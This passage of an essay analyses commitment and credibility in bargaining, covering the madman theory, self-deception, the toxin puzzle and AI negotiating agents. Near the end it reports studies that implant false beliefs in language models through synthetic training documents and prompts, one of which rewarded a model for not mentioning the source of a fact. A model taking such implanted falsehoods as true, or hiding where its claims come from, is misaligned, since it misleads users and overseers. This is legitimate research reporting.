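Better proof gives the listener better information, but it can also leave him facing more bound speakers, because a flexible speaker who learns that proof works may bind himself so that he can prove it. With a prior of 0.2 and proof available only to speakers whom circumstances have already bound, the listener averages 4.2. If every flexible speaker could also bind himself and prove it, the listener's average would fall to 1.

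Choosing to bind himself makes sense for a speaker only if he can prove he has done so, so a bare claim is less credible when he says the commitment was his choice. "My client gave me no authority to go lower" describes something that can happen to a negotiator against his will, whereas "I have made it impossible for myself to go lower" describes a choice. Speakers in the Granada experiment likewise chose to hold firm whatever happened much more often when they could prove it.

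A document can be convincing even if some flexible speakers can forge it. Suppose the listener's prior belief that the speaker is bound is 0.2, every bound speaker can produce a certain document, and a share *e* of flexible speakers can forge it. The document raises the listener's belief above 0.8 if *e* is below 1/16. The same limit applies to the share of flexible speakers who falsely claim to be bound. A document is better evidence than a bare claim only to the extent that it is harder for flexible speakers to produce.

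Imperfect proof works less well when speakers are bound only by choice. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) finds that even slight noise in how the second mover observes the first mover's choice eliminates the advantage of committing first. A listener who is certain that the speaker has stayed flexible will treat any document showing otherwise as a mistake, and he will not give way. The speaker foresees this, so he has no reason to bind himself.

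### Refusing to look

A commitment that the listener never sees cannot influence him, so he may do better to refuse to look at any proof. Suppose circumstances have bound 20 percent of speakers, and a share *d* of the flexible ones would bind themselves if the listener would see it. If he looks, he yields to everyone who shows proof and averages 4.2 − 3.2*d*. If he makes it impossible for himself to look and speakers know this, no flexible speaker binds himself, and the listener holds against everyone and averages 4. Refusing is better for him if *d* is above 1/16, even though he will collide with the speakers bound by circumstances.

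The listener's refusal to read the contract must itself be a visible commitment. If he merely says, "I won't read it", he has made another bare claim. The speaker can sign the contract anyway and put it in front of him, and once the listener has read it, his best choice is to yield.

In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (2009), Poulsen and Roos tested whether 254 subjects in Copenhagen understood this. Two players divided 100 points by each demanding a share, and if the demands added up to more than 100, both got nothing. The first player's demand was final. A second player who saw a demand for 99 could do no better than demand the remaining 1, so the first player had good reason to ask for nearly everything. But the second player could decide beforehand not to see the demand. Poulsen and Roos expected an equal split if the first player knew about this decision.

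When the first player could see a refusal, fewer than 40 percent of second players refused at first, but more than 85 percent did by the end of 15 rounds, and the average was 70.7 percent. Only 18.2 percent refused when the first player could not see whether they had, and 11.2 percent when they decided after the demand had been made. Most subjects thus saw early that a hidden refusal was pointless, but needed practice to see the value of a visible one.

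In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) let paired subjects choose whether to go without free information in games of common and conflicting interests. The subjects recognized that giving up information can lead the other player to cooperate more. In a negotiation, though, the speaker may already have made the commitment before the listener can refuse to look at the proof. Refusing then can't deter the commitment, and the listener does better to examine the proof.

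## Claiming to be irrational or out of control

Some threats depend on the speaker's state of mind, which he can't show the listener as he could a contract or a jammed gear lever. A leader who started a nuclear war would probably destroy his own country too, so nobody expects a sane leader to do it on purpose. A leader who seems mad might do it, so his opponents may give way. Political scientists call this the madman theory.

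### From Ellsberg's lectures to Nixon's alert

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, set out the idea in public lectures in Boston in March 1959. One of them appeared in print as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). In it, a victim complies or resists, and the threatener then accepts the result or punishes the victim. Punishing usually costs the threatener something, which gives the victim a reason to doubt the threat. Ellsberg lists four remedies. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. (Hitler, he thought, really was irrational.)

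In a second lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness", Ellsberg distinguished two ways of seeming mad. One kind of blackmailer is "at least 1% likely to do anything", as McManus (2019) quotes him in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*. The other is perfectly consistent but has unusual payoffs, such as complete indifference to the costs of war. Ellsberg later told McManus that he had meant to warn Americans how their adversaries might behave, not to recommend the tactic.

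Schelling made similar points with the examples of an anarchist fanatic and of mental patients who gained power over other people by threatening suicide. In a passage McManus quotes, Schelling called it a paradox of deterrence that being thought fully rational does not always help.

Richard Nixon named the "madman theory" in 1968, in a conversation with his campaign adviser H. R. Haldeman. He wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything to end the war. His side would let slip that he was obsessed with communism and that "we can't restrain him when he is angry".

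In October 1969, President Nixon secretly put some nuclear forces on alert, hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam to negotiate. Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, report that the Soviets noticed changes in American forces but had no idea what they meant. Nixon had chosen forces whose movements the public and America's allies would not notice, which also made the signal hard to interpret. The alert won no concession, but it led the Air Force to relax some safety rules, and a bomber carrying nuclear weapons came close to an accident.

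### Three claims in one

Nixon's message combined three claims that ought to affect a listener differently.

"I do not care about the cost" is a claim about the speaker's payoffs. In the standoff example, if the speaker would rather collide than yield, his preferences bind him just as a penalty for yielding would. A listener who is sure of this should yield.

A speaker who says "I am unpredictable" is claiming much less. A listener who is certain that the speaker is erratic and will hold half the time should still hold, because a 50 percent chance of a collision is below the yield threshold of 0.8. But if the listener would lose 395 points in a collision, the threshold drops to 4/400, which is Ellsberg's 1 percent. Unpredictability is therefore a tactic for nuclear crises and should do little for somebody haggling over a house.

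A leader can claim that events are out of his hands without claiming to be irrational. Schelling argued that nuclear powers can't credibly threaten to start a war deliberately, but they can let a crisis become more dangerous, so that an accident or a rogue commander might start one. An opponent can judge some of this danger because he can see the ships and missiles. As Seitz and Talmadge point out, a would-be madman has to go further and persuade his opponent that he might escalate even while still in control.

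An aide can claim that his boss is irrational. In 2017, President Donald Trump objected when his trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, proposed to give South Korea 30 days to make concessions. According to Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*, Trump told Lighthizer to say instead that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute". The aide seems to be reporting a worry about his boss, but he wants the concession as much as his boss does.

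### Why saying it proves little

Like other bare claims, all of these are unreliable. A sane speaker gains if the listener thinks he is mad, so he will say whatever a madman would say.

The claim may even make a listener less likely to think the speaker is mad, since people who really are mad may not say so. If 20 percent of mad speakers and 60 percent of sane ones claimed to be mad, hearing the claim would lower the probability that the speaker is mad from 0.1 to under 0.04. A calculating speaker who realized this would act mad instead of claiming to be.

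Nikita Khrushchev acted as if he were out of control. In 1958, he gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms on Berlin and threatened war if they refused. He made drunken threats of nuclear war at dinner, and the British foreign secretary called him a madman capable of anything. Nixon, then vice president, met him in Moscow and described him pounding the table with his veins bulging, but concluded that it was all for show. Khrushchev eventually backed down over Berlin.

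Nixon's act had a similar weakness a decade later, because the Soviets knew him as a shrewd politician. One Soviet official remarked that Nixon regularly exaggerated his intentions. Seitz and Talmadge argue that leaders acquire their reputations early in office and can't suddenly make others see them as madmen.

Other people can also make a leader's claim to be irrational or out of control less believable by visibly restraining the leader. In 1950, President Harry Truman said publicly that he had not ruled out using nuclear weapons in Korea. Four days later, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, came to Washington and eventually got a promise that Truman would consult Britain first. When Trump threatened North Korea in 2017, his secretaries of state and defense publicly played down the danger of war.

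An outburst may be more convincing from somebody who is usually calm. McManus cites Seanon Wong's research on the Berlin crisis, which indicates that anger can influence bargaining when the leader is normally stoic. Similarly, according to Fortune (2026), Nixon's erratic behavior stood out because the American system normally looked controlled. However, a sane leader can easily fake one outburst. Years of recklessness are harder to fake, but they give the listener a different reason not to yield.

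### The speaker who may strike anyway

Schelling observed that "one more step and I shoot" deters only if it implies that the speaker won't shoot someone who stops. A sane speaker can usually be trusted on this, since he gains nothing by shooting, but a mad one may shoot anyway.

Suppose that a mad speaker in the standoff example always holds if the listener holds. If the listener yields, he strikes regardless with probability *m*, which leaves the listener with 0 instead of 1. With *q* for the probability that the speaker is mad, yielding is worth 1 − *mq* and holding is still worth 5(1 − *q*). The listener does better to yield when

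*q* > 4 / (5 − *m*).

If *m* is 0.3, the threshold rises from 0.8 to about 0.851, so a belief of 0.85 is no longer enough. Sane speakers might also strike after a concession, to keep appearing irrational. If they do so as often as irrational speakers, yielding is worth 1 − *m* against either type, and the threshold becomes 0.8 + 0.2*m*, which is 0.86 when *m* is 0.3.

These increases are small because the listener has only 1 point left to lose after yielding. A country that has given up territory or weapons may have much more to lose. If a strike after a concession would leave the listener with −5, he should not yield when *m* is above one in six, even if he is certain the speaker is mad.

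So the listener's response depends on how much safer giving in would make them. McManus builds a typology on this, using two distinctions. The first is between leaders who calculate rationally from extreme preferences and leaders who sometimes don't weigh the consequences at all, for instance when angry. The second is between situational madness, which is confined to certain issues or provocations, and dispositional madness, which is part of everything the leader does.

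The table adds illustrative numbers to her four types. The numbers are for a listener who would lose 395 points in a war whether or not he yielded. If a mad speaker goes to war with probability *h* when the listener holds and *m* when the listener yields, the threshold is 4/(400*h* − 396*m*).

| How the leader seems mad | War if listener holds / yields | Belief needed to yield | McManus's prediction for the leader |
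|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme preferences on one issue | 100% / 0% | 0.01 | Helpful |
| Extreme preferences on everything | 100% / 99% | 0.50 | Harmful |
| Loses control when provoked | 5% / 0% | 0.20 | Potentially helpful |
| May lose control at any time | 5% / 4% | 0.96 | Harmful |

Another reason McManus calls dispositional madness harmful is that an opponent who thinks war is coming anyway may prefer to fight before the leader gets stronger.

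McManus's example of extreme preferences on one issue is Hitler's demand in 1938 for the Sudetenland, the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, called him "half mad" that September, but reported after meeting him that he showed no signs of insanity. McManus argues that Britain gave way partly because its leaders believed, or hoped, that Hitler's extreme demands went no further than uniting Germans. They were wrong, and anyone who yields to a madman risks making the same mistake about how far his demands go.

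American officials saw Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi as mad in general. The United States bombed Libya in 1986 and invaded Iraq in 2003. But it was so much stronger than either country that it could bear the losses from fighting, and McManus uses the cases to check whether her theory is plausible, not to prove it. She also takes the opponents' beliefs as given and leaves open whether a leader can create such beliefs deliberately.

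### Leaders whom the press called mad

McManus later tested the theory statistically in *Crazy like a Fox* (2021), using news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness. She tested whether such a reputation deters attacks, using 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders in particular years. She also tested whether opponents fight back once a leader has started a military dispute, using 759 disputes. The figures here follow a correction that McManus (2020) published after finding an error in her measure of relative military strength.

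A reputation for madness did not deter disputes. In an average pair of leaders, the chance that one would start a dispute with the other in a given year was about 0.7 percent. The estimates imply that this chance would rise to about 1.1 percent if the potential target had a slight reputation for madness, and to about 6 percent if the reputation was strong.

A strong reputation didn't help leaders who started disputes either. Their targets fought back in 42 percent of all disputes, and the estimates imply that a strong reputation would raise a 42 percent chance of resistance to about 59 percent. A slight reputation had no clear effect overall, but it reduced resistance when the leader's country had less than about 40 percent of the two sides' combined military capabilities. McManus thinks this is because a weaker country poses less of a future threat to those who give in to it.

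McManus's result on deterrence is the firmer of the two. It holds across her many alternative tests, including one limited to pairs that had been in a dispute within the previous 15 years. Reporters may call a leader mad because he is always in conflict with somebody, but she controls for recent disputes. The result on fighting back rests on very few cases, since leaders with a strong reputation for madness started only about 14 of the 759 disputes. It also disappears when she averages reputations over five or ten years.

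### Why the studies disagree

In *Madman or Mad Genius*, Schwartz (2023) offers clearer support for the theory than most earlier work. In five survey experiments, he found that perceived madness gives a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but does him significant harm at home. According to Responsible Statecraft, that harm can weaken the threat itself, because voters want competent leaders and turn against one who seems crazy, and foreign governments then doubt that he has enough support to carry it out. When Nixon tried to appear mad, he hid the attempt from the American public.

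Seitz and Talmadge conclude from their historical cases that the tactic rarely, if ever, succeeds. But they and Schwartz largely study different steps of the tactic. Nixon and Khrushchev failed mainly because their opponents did not think they were mad. A survey can supply that belief by describing a leader as mad. McManus's leaders already had a reputation for madness, but they had it in every dispute, so their opponents also had to consider what would happen after a concession.

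The findings are therefore compatible. Seeming mad can make a particular threat more believable, but few leaders manage to seem mad on purpose, and those with a lasting reputation for madness find it hard to make others believe their promises of peace.

The historical record may also make the tactic look less effective than it is, because leaders tend to try it when they want something their opponents would hardly give up under any pressure. Seitz and Talmadge, for example, count Trump's first-term threats against North Korea as a failure, but accept that the country was never likely to surrender its nuclear weapons. Such cases give some reason to doubt that madness confers special leverage, but they don't show how well the tactic would work for a smaller demand.

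### Threats handed over to a machine

A leader can make the claim "events are out of my hands" true by handing the launch decision to an automatic system. The leader then no longer has to seem mad, because the system removes the final choice, at which a flexible leader would back down.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, studied how the public might respond to such a threat. In September 2023 they recruited 800 British citizens, who all read the same basic scenario about a confrontation with Russia. About half then read a nuclear threat that relied on an automated system, and the rest read one that did not. The researchers considered Britain a relatively hard test of whether Russian threats can work, because it has its own nuclear weapons and could retaliate. They studied ordinary citizens because public opinion limits what leaders can do, and a leader can back down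 more easily if voters are willing to give in.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that artificial intelligence could make nuclear threats more effective. A government would still have to convince its opponent that the AI system exists and that nobody can switch it off. Announcing the system is only another unsupported claim, and a sane leader would want to keep a hidden off switch. The system could also misfire after the opponent had given in, which would bring back the problem of the speaker who strikes anyway.

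Governments have also said publicly that they will keep humans in charge. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites an American law that calls for human involvement in nuclear decisions and a 2024 agreement on this between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. A government that has made such a statement would have to contradict it to make an automated threat believable.

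### Trump's threats over trade and Iran

In April 2025, Trump announced sweeping tariffs. Keeping them in place would have hurt American consumers as well as foreign exporters, so the threat to do so had the same weakness as a nuclear threat, on a smaller scale. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the approach "strategic uncertainty" and said it meant not telling the other side where you would end up.

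James Boys, a researcher at University College London, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) that the madman approach brought new trade agreements and higher defense spending by NATO allies in Trump's first term, and that it has continued to work in his second. In Boys's view, other governments repeatedly assumed that Trump was bluffing and found out too late that he wasn't. Trump imposed tariffs on allies and adversaries, and he bombed Iran's nuclear facilities.

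Seitz and Talmadge (2025) argue in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* that Trump showed he cared about costs when he retreated from his most extreme tariffs after markets fell in April. Some people on Wall Street began to use the acronym TACO, for "Trump Always Chickens Out". Seitz and Talmadge accept that he won concessions from Britain, but attribute them mainly to American economic strength.

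Boys's evidence doesn't really show that seeming mad works. In his account, Trump carried out policies he had favored for decades, which suggests strong and unusual preferences. A government that studied those preferences could have predicted much of what he did.

Trump's mixed record could also have won concessions from some countries and not others even if nobody thought him mad. Suppose every trading partner saw a 50 percent chance that he would carry out a tariff threat. A country that depended heavily on American customers might have a yield threshold of 0.2 and should give way, while a country with a threshold of 0.8 should refuse. This roughly fits the events of spring 2025. Vietnam, Israel and the European Union offered to lower their trade barriers, while the United States cut its tariffs on China from 145 to 30 percent without getting any specific, substantive concession in return,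 as Responsible Statecraft reports.

The same disagreement recurred over Iran in 2026, when Trump threatened to destroy the country's infrastructure. The Cato Institute's *Trump's Madman Diplomacy Isn't Working on Iran* argues that frequent and outlandish threats lose credibility. It adds that Iran's leaders probably know how little Americans want another ground war in the Middle East. Boys gives more weight to the threats Trump has carried out, but he too expects opponents to call Trump's bluff more often as his behavior becomes familiar. He also warns that an opponent may attack first if it believes a threat.

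Even a threat that Iran fully believed might not have brought an agreement. Trump had withdrawn from the previous nuclear deal in 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying with it. Seitz and Talmadge argued in 2020 that this gave Iran little reason to sign another, since it could expect new demands afterward and would be in a weaker position to resist them. Similarly, Canada renegotiated its trade agreement with the United States at Trump's insistence during his first term, and he reopened the issue in his second.

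## Coming to believe one's own claim

A negotiator who could back down but keeps repeating that he cannot may come to believe it. He may then refuse to yield when the time comes, which would make his claim true. Most false claims don't become true because the speaker believes them. For example, a seller who convinces himself that his unreliable car is reliable does not make it any more reliable.

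### Three kinds of conviction

A sales agent says he cannot go below $900, though he could. He might come to mean it because he acquires a false belief, because his desires change, or because he makes a resolution.

The false belief might be that his employer would dismiss him for going lower. Suppose he thinks that yielding would get him dismissed with probability *r*, and that dismissal would lower his payoff in the standoff example by 2 points. Yielding then seems worth 1 − 2*r* to him and a collision is worth 0, so he holds if *r* is above 1/2. If he thought dismissal would lower his payoff by 10 points, a probability just over 0.1 would be enough, so he doesn't have to be sure that he is bound. But the belief keeps him from yielding only until he learns that it is false, and the listener can suggest that he phone his employer.

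His desires change if, for example, he becomes so angry at the pressure that he would rather lose the sale than give in. He then has no mistaken belief, so no telephone call will release him, though his anger may cool.

Someone who has resolved to hold would still rather yield than collide and knows he is free to yield, but he will carry out his decision.

Each of these is a commitment only if it lasts until the speaker's final choice. Even a listener who is certain that the speaker is sincere should hold if there is more than a 20 percent chance that the speaker will reconsider.

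### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in the 1970s that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. Von Hippel and Trivers develop the idea in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). Conscious liars may give themselves away, and lying takes mental effort. People who believe what they say avoid both problems. Others may also punish them less if the truth comes out, because they were mistaken and didn't lie.

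In a standoff, though, a speaker who has deceived himself does worse than a liar if the claim fails to make the other side yield. He holds and gets 0, whereas the liar can still yield and get 1.

The economist Robert Frank made a similar argument about emotions in *Passions within Reason* (1988). In one example, a thief considers stealing a $200 briefcase. The owner would lose $300 in earnings by going to court, so he would not go if he cared only about money. But if the thief knows that the owner would be angry enough to go anyway, he leaves the briefcase alone, and the owner never has to lose the $300.

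The thief has to be able to recognize such an owner. Frank argued that people often can, because many outward signs of emotion are hard to produce deliberately. But he expected some fakers to remain, because if nearly everybody is sincere, people stop bothering to check and faking becomes profitable again.

### How visible sincerity must be

If the listener can't tell a sincere speaker from a pretender, a speaker never gains by becoming sincere, and he loses 1 point whenever the listener holds. Suppose one speaker in five is sincere, meaning that he believes he is bound and will hold. If a flexible speaker now convinces himself, the listener's belief stays at 0.2. The listener still holds, and the speaker, now holding too, gets 0 instead of 1. If the prior were above 0.8, the listener would yield, and the speaker would get 5 whether or not he had convinced himself.

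Flexible speakers could gain as a group. If more than three quarters of them convinced themselves that their claims were true, and listeners knew this, listeners would yield to every speaker. But each speaker would do just as well if only the others convinced themselves.

Now suppose that listeners can partly distinguish sincere speakers from pretenders. If a listener recognizes sincerity 90 percent of the time and 5 percent of pretenders fool him, his belief about a speaker who seems sincere is

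(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.818,

and he yields. If 10 percent of pretenders fool him, the figure is 0.692, and he holds. At a prior of 0.2, a sincere speaker must be at least 16 times as likely as a pretender to seem sincere.

Actual lie detection falls far short of this. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed the research in 2006 and found that people without special aids believed 61 percent of true statements and 53 percent of lies. Instruments such as the polygraph may do better, although their accuracy is hard to establish. Wapner (2024) cites estimates that they correctly classify 70 to 80 percent of true statements and the same share of lies. The table applies these figures to the standoff.

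| Who or what judges | Sincere speakers recognized | Pretenders believed | Belief after a speaker seems sincere (prior 0.2) | Prior needed before the listener yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good judge | 90% | 5% | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Slightly worse judge | 90% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Instruments, high estimate | 80% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Instruments, low estimate | 70% | 30% | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Unaided people | 61% | 53% | 0.22 | 0.78 |

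An unaided listener therefore learns almost nothing from how sincere the speaker seems. Most of the experiments Bond and DePaulo reviewed involved strangers with little at stake, so a listener who has known the speaker for years may learn more.

The speaker's incentives also depend on these rates. Suppose the prior is high enough for the listener to yield to anyone who seems sincere. With the very good judge, a sincere speaker expects 4.5 and a pretender expects 1.2, so a flexible speaker would gain by convincing himself if he can. With the unaided listener, a sincere speaker expects 3.05 and a pretender 3.12. Pretending is slightly better here because it works nearly as often and leaves the speaker free to yield when it fails.

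As with proof, a listener known to recognize real conviction may also meet more speakers who have acquired it.

### Which desires survive

People rarely choose their tempers deliberately, but evolution could favor tempers that help those who have them. Economists study this with models in which people act on their desires, but their actual payoffs determine how many successors they leave. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved in 2007 that the results depend on whether people can see each other's desires.

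If nobody can see the players' dispositions, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the actual payoffs. In chicken with the standoff payoffs and simultaneous moves, drivers who meet at random and have no distinguishing roles must therefore hold two thirds of the time overall, for an average payoff of 5/3. Even if some drivers are incapable of yielding, they gain no advantage, because the others hold less often and the overall rate stays at two thirds.

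If people can see each other's desires perfectly, any stable outcome must be efficient. In chicken, that means both drivers yield and get 3 each. Otherwise, newcomers who recognized and yielded to one another, but treated everyone else as the existing drivers do, would do better than the existing drivers and spread. So although visible obstinacy can help one driver against an opponent willing to yield, a population that often collides because of it is not stable.

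In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) apply similar methods to beliefs about oneself, studying how overconfidence could evolve. They also show how to adapt these methods to cases where others observe a person's preferences only imperfectly.

### Measuring self-deception

In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested whether people become more confident when confidence might earn them money. Their 288 subjects in Munich took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by persuading other subjects, who played employers, that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before anyone met an employer, all subjects privately stated the probability that they had scored in the top two, and could earn more by stating it accurately.

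Subjects who expected to persuade somebody gave an average probability of 62.0 percent, compared with 57.8 percent for the rest. This difference is only just statistically significant, and is not significant without one unusually pessimistic subject. But in a second experiment with 400 subjects, the gap was larger, at 60.8 against 54.4 percent. The researchers looked for signs that subjects deceived themselves to feel less guilty about lying, and found none.

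The first experiment tested whether confidence persuades. Its 144 contestants received feedback that was right three times in four, so some became more or less confident by chance. Each then met four employers face to face and spoke one sentence, giving the probability that he or she was in the top two. For every percentage point the feedback added to a contestant's private confidence, employers' estimates rose by 0.32 points. Part of the effect came from the number the contestant stated, and part from other cues.

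Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) likewise found that subjects who expected to persuade others overestimated how well they had done, and that greater confidence made them more persuasive. When they could gather information about their performance, they searched in ways that tended to bring good news. A sales agent might similarly avoid making the telephone call to protect a convenient belief about his limits.

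These results support Trivers's theory, but the effects are small compared with what a standoff requires. In Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiments, the prospect of persuading somebody raised confidence by 4 to 6 points. Multiplying that by 0.32 gives a rise of only 1 or 2 points in the listener's estimate, which would have to rise by 60 in the standoff with a prior of 0.2. The subjects also risked little by overrating themselves. A speaker who convinces himself that he cannot yield risks a collision, which should make him less inclined to convince himself. Neither experiment tested beliefs of that kind.

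### Whether one can decide to mean it

A speaker who understands all this might try to become sincere on purpose. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) gives a reason to doubt that this is possible. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A perfectly reliable brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, and if you have it, you will be paid by morning. You are then free not to drink.

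By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, because whether you get the money will already be settled. You know this at midnight, so it is hard to see how you could intend to drink. Planning to form the intention now and change your mind later doesn't help, because somebody with that plan doesn't intend to drink. You could hire a killer to shoot you if you didn't drink, or a hypnotist to implant the intention, but the contract forbids both. Kavka concludes that "one cannot intend whatever one wants to intend", because intentions depend on reasons for acting, much as beliefs depend on evidence.

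A flexible speaker who tries to resolve "I will hold even if the listener holds" has the same problem. If the listener does hold, the speaker will have a reason to yield and none to collide. He hopes this will never happen, which makes the resolution less frightening, but he still has to intend to collide if it does. Kavka's scanner would detect the intention, so the problem remains even for a speaker whose sincerity everybody could see.

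Kavka allows an exception for people who take pride in never breaking a promise to themselves. They have a reason to drink the toxin in the afternoon, and a speaker like that would have a reason to keep the commitment. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, reports that philosophers still disagree about what prevents everyone else from forming the intention.

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that a rational person could form such intentions. In 1984, he argued that if it is rational to intend nuclear retaliation as a deterrent, it is also rational to retaliate if deterrence fails. If so, a speaker could resolve to hold firm without expecting to act irrationally. Gauthier narrowed this view in *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994). There he argues that carrying out an intention is irrational for someone who expects to end up worse off than if they had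 never formed it, and that forming such an intention is then irrational too.

Drinking the toxin passes this test, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. A sincere promise can pass it too. But a speaker who carries out "I will hold" against a listener who has held fails it, because he gets 0 and would have got 1 if he had never formed the intention. So even Gauthier's later theory, which defends keeping one's word at some sacrifice, doesn't support the resolution that a flexible speaker needs. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele 1996) criticizes both Gauthier's treatment of the puzzle and Kavka's conclusions.

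### Parfit's drug

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Derek Parfit accepts that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, but denies that this makes the resulting acts rational. He adapts a case from Schelling in which a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. To resist the threat, the man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. Threats can no longer influence him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out.

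Parfit specifies that the robber sees the man take the drug, or recognizes its effects from a characteristic look in the man's eyes. If the robber noticed nothing, he would go on making threats, and the man could no longer respond to them sensibly.

While drugged, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's view these acts are rational because they result from a disposition that benefits him. Parfit finds this very hard to believe. The man's disposition protects him, and the acts are only "unwelcome side-effects".

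Parfit also describes two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One has a bomb and becomes someone who always carries out threats. The other escapes slavery by becoming someone who always ignores them. Then the first, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The other ignores the threat, and they both die. Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring this threat would be rational, but later revised his view to avoid that conclusion. The case also shows that conviction on both sides is dangerous even when it is visible. If the speaker and the listener in the standoff have both become unable to yield, they will collide.

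Whether keeping the commitment would be rational matters less to the listener than whether the speaker will keep it. The philosophical dispute about its rationality matters mainly to a speaker who wants to become convinced of their own claim by reasoning. Parfit points out that it is hard to acquire a belief merely because having it would be useful, and that doing so might require drugs or hypnosis.

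### Beliefs trained into language models

A developer can change what a language model treats as true by training it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared ways of getting a model to treat false claims as true, such as that cakes normally bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They put the claim in the model's instructions, edited the parts of the network associated with the claim, or trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

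Editing worked poorly. Models with the fact in their instructions used it in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, but often gave it up when a second model argued against it over four turns. Models trained on the documents usually kept it and argued back. They also mostly kept it when the researchers told them their training had included something false and to reason from first principles. Giving a model more time to reason made little difference.

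The training was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. A model might use that law to solve a physics problem, then call it false when asked to criticize a text containing it. Slocum and colleagues also tested the models' internal activity for signs of implanted falsehoods. The test detected most of them but missed the most plausible ones.

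This method needs a new round of training for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to accept whatever fact a user places in a marked part of its instructions. They trained it on documents about up to 10,000 facts and tested it on new ones. They count a response as showing belief if the model acts on the fact without citing its instructions as the source. On simple questions, 9 percent of the original model's responses showed belief, compared with 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

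The result was weaker under pressure. When a user asked whether the model was sure and then told it that authoritative sources disagreed, it gave up the fact more often than models trained on that fact alone. This is the most important test for a negotiator, because a listener who refuses to yield will also argue. The researchers found no sign that the model internally represented the fact as false.

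Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for not mentioning its instructions, which raised the measured rate of belief. They warn that the reward makes this measure less trustworthy, because the model may have learned only to stop mentioning where the fact came from. A listener has the same problem with a human speaker who has practiced sounding sincere.

Neither study implanted a belief about the model's own freedom to make concessions. A claim such as "My client will not accept less than $900" contradicts nothing a model is likely to have learned, and such facts were among the easiest to implant by training on a single fact. They were harder to implant with Sutradhar and Roger's method, because the model tended to attribute them to its instructions. That might do no harm in a negotiation, since real limits usually come from instructions too.

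A model with an implanted limit could state it sincerely and might keep to it under pressure. But its owner may know that the limit is false and be free to remove it. Similarly, a company might tell its human sales agent that the lowest acceptable price is $900 when it would take $800. The agent's sincerity is good evidence of what the company told him, but not of what it would accept if he failed to make a sale.

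## What changes when the speaker is a software agent

If an owner can drop a limit that their AI negotiating agent falsely claims to have, they can usually drop a real one too. The agent may therefore describe its instructions correctly and still be wrong about what will happen if the listener refuses to concede. This affects how much weight the listener can give to the agent's honesty, its record and its proofs.

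### Fixed rules and owners who can change them

A program can reject every offer below $900 without getting tired or embarrassed, so real commitments may be more common among software agents than among people. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect that people will want to build agents that can make credible commitments. Both points concern what is possible, so a listener can't infer from them how many agents in use are actually bound.

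The listener also has to consider whether the agent's owner will override it. Suppose every agent in a market follows a rule to hold, but some owners override the rule when the listener holds too. In the standoff example, the listener should yield only if fewer than one owner in five would override the rule. If one agent in ten has no such rule, the limit falls to one owner in nine.

An agent's commitment is more credible when its owner has no time to intervene. Hammond and colleagues note that some commitments may be credible only insofar as humans can't intervene, which gives owners a reason to hand more decisions to machines. Their examples include the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, built to guarantee nuclear retaliation if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Owners may also leave a machine alone when they could stop it. In 2003 an American missile defense system shot down a British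 plane, although its operators had a minute to override it. In a price negotiation that lasts a week, an owner has far more time to reconsider, so the agent's commitment is less credible.

Hammond and colleagues call the power to commit dual-use because it can support both cooperation and extortion. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) likewise lists commitment among the main cooperative capabilities and warns that some of these are closely related to coercive ones. To limit the danger, Hammond and colleagues suggest keeping humans involved where the stakes are high and designing agents that can renegotiate, either of which would make an agent's claim that it cannot back down less believable.

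Owners can also replace the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists swapping an altered model into a running agent as a threat that identity systems must deal with. According to *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), an agent's behavior can depend on a model, an adapter and tools that come from different parties, so parties other than the owner may be able to change it.

### Promises an agent cannot keep

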